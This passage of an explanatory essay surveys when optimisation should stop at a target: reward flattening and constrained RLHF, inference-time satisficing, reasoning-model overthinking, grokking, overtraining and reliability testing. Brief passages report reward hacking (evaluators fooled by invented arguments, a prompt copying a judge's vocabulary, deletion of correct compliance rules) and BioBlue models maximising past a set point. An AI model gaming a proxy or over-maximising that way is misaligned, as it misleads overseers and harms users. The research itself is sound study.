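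PAR's advantage was smaller with another algorithm, GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. Llama's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% when trained on the raw score. With PAR, it declined more slowly but still ended near 62%, while ordinary DPO reached about 74%. For Qwen, the raw score finished slightly ahead of PAR, at 84% against 81%.

Fu and colleagues think PAR helps mainly by stabilising the *critic*, a second network that predicts rewards in PPO and that GRPO doesn't have. PAR may also help less in GRPO because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Take three answers that score 4, 5 and 6 points above the reference. The sigmoid squeezes their rewards into the range from 0.982 to 0.998, but dividing by the standard deviation undoes most of this flattening. The results are −1.36,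 0.36 and 1.00, compared with −1.22, 0 and 1.22 from the raw scores.

To check the AI judge, GPT-5-nano, two of the researchers rated 200 pairs of answers. They preferred PAR's answer in 70.0% and 71.5% of the pairs, close to the judge's 68.5%. Each researcher agreed with the judge on about three-quarters of the individual pairs, and the two agreed with each other on 78%. These results support the overall win rate, although the raters were not independent of the project.

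PAR's reference is a strange target for a system that already has a margin, because it rewards the model for beating its own earlier answers and pushes hardest at the start of training, however good those answers were. A developer who wanted training to stop at a requirement would have to use a barely adequate answer as the reference. If the model already scored 4 points above that answer, one more point would add less than 0.02 to the reward. The canned refusals that Wang and colleagues used for harmlessness are closer to such a reference than their 85th percentile for helpfulness, which is a higher target than most of the model's existing answers reach.

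### Holding each reward at its useful limit

Training can also stop pushing on a reward by changing its weight. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call the score at which a reward stops tracking quality its *proxy point*. Their most successful method keeps the language model as close as possible to its base distribution, on the condition that

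average score on reward i = θᵢ

for every reward i, where θᵢ is that reward's proxy point.

Each reward has a weight that changes during training. While the average score is below the target θ, the weight rises and training pushes the score up. If the score goes past θ, the weight falls and can become negative, which pushes the score back down. Once every score is on target, the model still has an incentive to return towards ordinary behaviour, which a flattened reward does not provide.

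Moskovitz and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which had to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording of the model's line matched the real reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They judged quality by averaging several other automatic measures of the text instead of using human ratings.

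To find the proxy points, they trained the model on each reward alone and watched the quality score rise and then fall. They also fitted a surface to the results and found its highest point, because the rewards affect each other. The pair of targets at that point worked better than the two separate peaks.

In five runs of each method, constrained training finished with a higher quality score than standard training with fixed weights. The comparison was reasonably fair because each method used ten preliminary runs, which standard training used to find good weights and constrained training used to find proxy points. Constrained training also held up better when training lasted three times as long.

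Moskovitz and colleagues also tried looser conditions. One version, which required each score to reach *at least* θ, also beat standard training, but its intent score kept climbing past the proxy point and it ended slightly behind the exact version. Another maximised the sum of the rewards while keeping each at or below θ. It did worse than the other two, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. An upper limit is therefore not enough if the method still pushes the rewards towards it.

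They also tried lowering and raising the targets by 10%. With lower targets, quality improved faster at first but levelled off sooner. The model never met the higher targets, so it kept optimising the rewards past the point where they were useful, and quality fell. Both errors reduced quality, but a proxy point marks where quality peaks, which may be far above what a user requires. In that case, a target set slightly too low gives up only surplus quality, while one set too high can make quality decline.

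Finding the targets takes some access to the true goal or a better measure of it. Moskovitz and colleagues developed a version that searches for them during a single training run, which saves a lot of computation. It still has to check quality at each step, and in one run it settled on a lower peak. For a later comparison, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single learned reward model. The researchers trained several models without a limit, compared their scores with those of a stronger reward model and kept the most cautious proxy point. A system that already meets its goal with margin has ample room to be that cautious.

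### Setting the target when the model answers

Retraining a model for every requirement is expensive. Chehade and colleagues proposed SITAlign in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), a method that applies requirements while the model writes. It borrows Simon's idea of satisficing but uses it for only some of the goals. One reward, such as helpfulness, is still as high as possible, while the others only have to reach a threshold:

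maximise reward 1, subject to reward 2 ≥ β₂, reward 3 ≥ β₃ and so on,

with a penalty for leaving the base distribution.

For each token the model writes, SITAlign takes ten likely candidates and estimates from possible continuations how each would affect the final rewards. It then gives each secondary reward a weight. If the answer is on course to exceed its threshold for that reward, the ideal weight is zero and the reward no longer affects the choice. Otherwise the weight rises, which favours tokens that help to meet the threshold.

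Chehade and colleagues used GPT-4's judgments to set their thresholds. They generated answers to safety-related prompts with Zephyr-7B-β and scored them for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of those scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so they chose −12 as the threshold.

They also compared SITAlign with MOD, a method that maximises a weighted sum of the rewards, again with GPT-4 as the judge. On the safety prompts, SITAlign met the harmlessness threshold, and its rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3% better than MOD's. When the secondary reward was humour, the improvement was about 10%. MOD did better on the secondary rewards, as expected, since it kept optimising them. Raising SITAlign's harmlessness threshold brought small gains that soon levelled off, and made the answers less helpful.

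These results support not giving up helpfulness for more harmlessness than anyone needs, but they don't establish that the harmlessness threshold was high enough. Chehade and colleagues used GPT-4 both to choose the threshold and to judge the answers, so any harm it misses would affect neither the threshold nor the evaluation. The threshold also applies to an average, so individual answers can still fall far short of it. SITAlign still maximises the helpfulness reward and can therefore over-optimise it. Chehade and colleagues leave open whether satisficing reduces over-optimisation.

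Another way to limit optimisation is to steer fewer of the model's choices. The method in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) intervenes only where the *entropy* of the model's next-token prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, is above a threshold. A threshold of about 1.0 worked best across the models tested. Lowering it made the method steer more tokens, which brought no further improvement and often made the answers slightly worse. The threshold limits how often the method intervenes, but the method cannot detect whether an answer is already good enough.

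### A target on a misleading score

All these methods work best when the proxy goes wrong mainly at high scores, as the reward model did above 0.8 in Fu and colleagues' test. If the proxy is already wrong at the target, reaching the target can itself cause harm. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that an evaluator may give a valid proof and an invented argument the same score, in which case no target on that score can separate them.

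In Wahi's example, the changed prompt copied a judge's vocabulary. A developer who required 75% would have stopped at a pass rate of 80%, with an apparent margin of 5 points but a system no better at finding defects. Stopping would at least have prevented the prompt from drifting further towards the judge's preferences. Wahi also mentions an incident in which incorrect labels led the optimisation process to delete correct compliance rules.

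The better measure used to set the target can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues note that human raters sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want. A proxy point based on such ratings would be too high, and the constrained method would then hold the model at that point.

### When the model has to stop by itself

These methods limit what training or sampling rewards, but a finished model may still fail to stop when a user gives it a target. Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) tested this in BioBlue, a set of text-based simulations. In some of them, a language model has to keep a quantity near a set point, where too much is as bad as too little. The models often managed this for a while, then began to push the quantity up without limit. When they had several quantities to balance, they sometimes maximised one and neglected the rest. Other runs succeeded to the end.

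The same models could follow the instruction for many steps, so they had probably understood it. But their failures don't prove a hidden goal of maximising, because a long record of similar actions might also lead a model to repeat and exaggerate the pattern. A flawed proxy can't explain the failures, because the user sets the target in these tests and the simulation measures the quantity exactly.

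Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can have a milder problem. Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* that these models often solved an easy problem on the first attempt, then worked through it again in other ways with little gain in accuracy. The extra work is mostly wasted, but it can occasionally catch a mistake, and the model has no certain way to check its first answer.

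A common way to train these models is to give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one. This reward is capped, but it gives the model no reason to stop early. Like the agent that keeps checking its pink car, the model can only gain by checking again, unless the reward includes a small penalty for length. The developer has to choose the size of that penalty, and one that suits easy sums may make the model stop too soon on hard problems.

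BioBlue and the study of overlong reasoning both tested models that developers have since replaced, so neither shows how often current models go on too long. The experiments on flattened rewards and constraints used fairly small models. Qwen3-4B-Base, one of the newer models, did about as well without a flattened reward, so developers can't assume that a fix for an older model will improve a newer one.

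## When going on past the target is worth it

Stopping at a target has a downside if results above it still matter, or if the system only appears to have reached it. Cotton-Barratt's *Don't Over-Optimize Things* lists three situations where a lot of optimisation is good, and a margin affects each differently.

### Cotton-Barratt's conditions

Heavy optimisation suits people who understand their purpose so well that more reflection would add little, such as a player in a chess final. Cotton-Barratt adds that if someone has thought hard about how a proxy could mislead them and still isn't worried, that is a sign they can optimise hard.

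A clear purpose removes much of the danger of over-optimising, but it doesn't make a surplus useful. A chess player who is a queen ahead gets nothing extra for winning by more pieces. It is still worth her while to think carefully about each move, because that makes her less likely to overlook a counterattack and lose.

Optimising also makes sense for someone who doesn't know how much the options differ. Cotton-Barratt points out that some options are hundreds of times better than others in ways that matter, and that people are bad at grasping such differences. Someone who has met a target with margin may miss them. Suppose a donor wants to save at least 10 lives and finds a charity that would save 15. If another charity could save 1,500 with the same money, beating the target by 5 is a bad reason to stop looking. Alice, by contrast, already has a taxi that gets her to the meeting in time,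 and no other route could be that much better for her. Not knowing how much the options differ is therefore a reason to keep looking only if a surplus is worth having, and the optimiser's stopping rule still limits the search.

The remaining condition is that people use optimisation to generate ideas without committing to the top-scoring one. This is fairly safe for Bob when Alice has time to spare, because he can discard every new idea and book the taxi. His bad ideas may even help, because Alice's reaction to the street runway would show him what she left out of her instruction. But if he considers 1,000 routes and shows her only the fastest five, all five may have drawbacks that neither of them notices.

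### When maximising is right

Stuart Armstrong goes further in *When Goodharting is optimal*, arguing that the robot should sometimes behave in ways that look like a clear case of Goodhart's law.

His robot is on a row of three squares, and each turn it can stay or move one square. Its true goal is to spend time on either the left square or the right one, where it scores one point per turn, but it can't find out which. It gives the left square a probability of 50.1% and the right 49.9%. The best policy is to stay on the left square forever, although the two goals are almost equally likely.

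Armstrong considers an agent that wants the right square but doesn't yet know which square the robot will favour. If each square is equally likely to be the favourite, this policy gives the agent half a point per turn on average. Walking back and forth would give it only a quarter of a point, because the robot would spend half its time in the middle. The agent would therefore approve of the policy in advance and object only after learning that the robot had picked the left.

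The robot could also change sides just once, spending 500 of its 1,000 turns on the left, one in the middle and 499 on the right. Its expected score would be 499.5 points, compared with 501 for staying on the left. Staying is slightly better if every point is equally valuable, but changing sides is far better if 400 points are enough, because it is certain to reach 400 and staying on the left has only a 50.1% chance.

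A requirement is an extreme form of diminishing returns, and Armstrong thinks milder forms explain part of our fear of Goodhart's law. In one version of his example, the robot earns 1/(log n + 1) points for a turn on a square where it has already spent n turns, which is about 0.13 points after 1,000 turns. If the robot also discounts the future, its best policy is to keep returning to both squares. Armstrong suspects that human values have similar diminishing returns, since we would not give up all the fun in the universe for twice as much friendship.

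Maximising can also go wrong when the robot gives the true goal too little weight. Human goals are complicated, and a learning process biased towards simple explanations will assign them a low probability or leave them out. The robot may also neglect a true goal that is hard to achieve in favour of easier ones, though Armstrong thinks designers can fix this by putting all the goals on a common scale.

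Mistakes are less serious when the goals are compatible. Suppose the robot could stand on another square worth 0.7 points if the left goal is correct and 0.5 if the right one is. It would expect 0.60 points per turn there and 0.50 on the left, so it would choose the compromise without any special caution.

Armstrong concludes that designers need not worry too much about Goodhart's law if they allow for all these problems, but he thinks the hardest part will be ensuring that the true goal gets enough weight. One reader doubted that a robot could learn how quickly returns diminish. Another noted that the robot in the example can't gather information, and that an agent that can should almost always do so before settling on a proxy. Armstrong's argument therefore justifies maximising only under quite narrow conditions. A system that gains nothing above its requirement doesn't meet those conditions,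 because its returns have diminished to zero.

### Training after the last error

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when training continues after a model gets every training example right. They analysed classifiers that separate two kinds of example with a straight boundary. They proved that ordinary gradient descent, which lowers the loss in small steps, eventually moves the boundary to where its distance from the nearest example is largest. Machine-learning researchers call this distance the margin, which is different from the surplus over a requirement.

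It does so because the nearest examples have the most influence. Each example pulls on the boundary with a strength of roughly e⁻ˢ, where s is its score. If two examples have scores of 1 and 2, the first pulls about 2.7 times as hard as the second. The scores grow as training continues, and once they reach 5 and 10, the first pulls about 148 times as hard.

The margin improves slowly. After t steps, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, but the gap to the largest possible margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues also trained a neural network to classify images.

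| Passes through the data | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

Extending the training from 2,000 to 4,000 passes corrected only about two images in 10,000. The validation loss rose throughout because the network became more confident about the images it still got wrong. Soudry and colleagues advise developers to decide when to stop by looking at the validation error, since the loss was lowest when the error was highest. That is good advice for someone who needs only the label, but the rising loss is a real harm to anyone who also relies on the network's stated confidence.

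In 2020, Takashi Ishida and colleagues proposed flooding, a method that stops the training loss from falling to zero. The developer chooses a small loss b, and training minimises |loss − b| + b. If b is 0.02 and the loss has fallen to 0.01, training pushes it back up. They reported that flooding improved performance on new data. The model keeps changing under flooding, so this result is compatible with the benefits of continuing after zero error. It is evidence against driving the loss to zero, but it doesn't establish that training should end sooner.

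In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues described a much larger benefit of long training, which they called *grokking*. A small network learns to answer all its training questions, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly gets those right too. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, reproduced this with a network that classifies handwritten digits. Its training accuracy levelled off between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, and its accuracy on new digits peaked at about a million. When they continued training to 10 million steps, accuracy on new digits fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Penalising large weights reduced this fall.

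Grokking is a reason to distrust the training score as a proxy, but it isn't an example of improving a system that already meets its goal, because the network still fails on new questions when its training score is perfect. Grokking also seems to be uncommon. Researchers first saw it on small algorithmic tasks, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that producing it with other kinds of data has required artificially large starting weights. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) describes a related delay in language models with 35 to 130 million parameters, which learned grammatical patterns on familiar material before they could apply them to held-out examples.

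### Newer results from language models

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained language models on worked solutions to reasoning problems. Every run in the table had 51,200 training updates, so models that repeated their data more often saw fewer distinct examples. The last three columns give average accuracy on tests of mathematics and science.

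| Passes | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Repetition helped all three models at first. Once they had almost memorised the training solutions, Olmo3-7B levelled off and the two Qwen models got worse. If the requirement were 25%, Qwen3-4B would meet it with a margin of 4.1 points after 8 passes and miss it after 32. However, each row is a separate run with fewer examples, so a lack of variety may explain part of the decline.

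Kopiczko and colleagues suggest repeating the data until the model has memorised it. Stopping then would have been slightly too late for Qwen3-4B, which performed best when it predicted 96.1% of the training tokens correctly and had already declined by the time it reached 99.9%.

Reinforcement learning can also keep improving a model's test results after its training score levels off. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a single mathematics problem. Within 100 steps, it solved the problem almost every time. Its average result on six mathematics tests improved by a further 3.4% between steps 100 and 1,540. Training on a different problem brought a 9.9% improvement between steps 500 and 2,000. But with a training set of 1,209 problems, test results began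 to fall before the training score levelled off. Solving one problem is weak evidence of mathematical ability, so it isn't surprising that a model trained on a single problem still had a lot to learn.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends stopping when accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, levels off at around 95%, because continuing after that "mostly buys noise". With GRPO, for example, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its answers earn full marks.

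Those solved problems can still help with a harder goal. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes a method that constructs failed attempts at solved problems to get new training signals. Over 80 steps, accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 22.1% to 32.7%. A developer who needs only school mathematics could stop, but one who needs competition mathematics still has no margin.

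The training reward may not help to decide between them. In *CircuitLens* (2026), its correlation with later test accuracy was −0.18, and the problem-selection method with the lowest reward, 0.265, led to the best accuracy on GSM8K.

### Longer pretraining can make a model fragile

Extra training can improve a model but make it worse after the next stage of development. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B from different points in pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. They then trained each version to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion before this second stage, but over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks after it. The researchers did not see this effect in 7-billion-parameter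 OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

The longer-trained model loses more when later training changes its weights. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the increase in loss as

½ × (distance moved)² × curvature,

where curvature measures how steeply the loss rises around the model's current weights. With invented numbers, suppose a base model has a loss of 3.00 and instruction training adds 0.05. Further pretraining lowers the base loss to 2.98 but doubles the curvature, so the same change now adds 0.10. The final loss rises from 3.05 to 3.08. As with the camera in the control example, better performance has reduced the system's tolerance for change.

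Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of this fragility to the learning rate, which sets the size of training steps. Developers usually reduce it late in pretraining. In SmolLM3-3B, sensitivity to changes in the weights stayed flat while the learning rate was constant. When the rate fell, sensitivity rose sharply and forgetting suddenly increased. Rofin and colleagues don't claim to have proved causality, and the amount of pretraining probably matters too, since Springer and colleagues found that sensitivity grew with more pretraining even in small models whose learning rates had all fallen to zero.

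More training can also restore some of the lost tolerance. Watts and colleagues trained an existing OLMo-2-1B model on another 50 billion tokens, using a method designed to find weights that still work well after small changes. When later trained on mathematics, the model forgot 31% less than one given the same extra training by the standard method. A developer whose base model is already good enough may therefore have a reason to keep training it, to make it more robust rather than to raise its score.

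### When the average hides failures

A good average can hide rare but serious failures. Suppose Alice's taxi usually takes 90 minutes, but on one trip in 200 it breaks down and takes four hours. The average is only 90.75 minutes, far below her limit of 180, but she misses one meeting in 200. A firm whose taxis break down once in 2,000 trips would lower the average by about 40 seconds and prevent nine-tenths of the missed meetings. Bob would be right to prefer that firm even though Alice doesn't need to arrive 40 seconds earlier.

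Tests can easily miss rare failures. A system that fails in 1% of uses has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 independent tests in a row. So after 300 tests without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. At that rate, a million uses would produce 10,000 failures. The true number may be much lower, but showing with the same confidence that it is no more than 10 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

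British safety law addresses a related question, which is how much further to reduce a risk that is already tolerable. Employers generally have to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". They may refuse a further safety measure if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The principle goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner killed when part of a roadway gave way.

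The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has used an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as a guide to the most that workers should normally face. Below 1 in a million, it doesn't usually require further action. A risk of 1 in 10,000 is a tenth of the upper limit, but the employer still has to consider improvements.

The employer also has to go further than an ordinary optimiser would. Suppose a machine has 100 failures a year, each causing £5,000 of harm, and a new guard would prevent half of them. The guard would prevent £250,000 of harm a year, so the optimiser would pay up to that amount. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the employer has to pay up to £750,000. The law doesn't set a fixed multiple, so the factor of three is only an illustration.

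This rule makes sense for safety because preventing one more death is no less valuable when deaths are already rare. It would make little sense for Alice's spare minutes. The rule is also about reducing the actual risk, so an employer who lowers *reported* accidents by discouraging reports has improved only a proxy.

### Becoming more certain that the system is good enough

Developers can also gather more evidence without changing the system. If the requirement is no more than one failure in 1,000 uses, about 3,000 tests without a failure are enough for 95% confidence that the system meets it. If one test fails, the developer needs about 4,750 tests in total.

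A real margin makes it easier to show that a system meets its requirement. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 uses has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. The chance rises to 74% if it fails once in 10,000 uses and 97% if it fails once in 100,000. So it can be worth making a system more reliable than its users need, because otherwise the developer may be unable to show that it is reliable enough.

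These figures depend on the tests resembling real use and on someone recognising every failure. Thousands of taxi rides in good weather would show little about how the taxis drive in snow. Random tests are also a poor measure of how reliable a system will be when its users deliberately look for ways to make it fail.

Testing can also show developers what to repair. If a taxi firm finds that most of its missed pickups come from one faulty dispatch screen, it can replace the screen without asking anyone to drive faster. Repairing the cause of a failure differs from training a model to score better on the tests, which may teach it to handle only those cases. But a repair can break something else, so developers need to run new tests afterwards.

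Testing has to end too. A capped agent may check its work forever if nothing penalises it for checking, but each test uses a developer's resources and is useful only if the result could change a decision. Spending a minute to confirm Alice's taxi is worthwhile while Bob can still order another one, but not once she is in the car.
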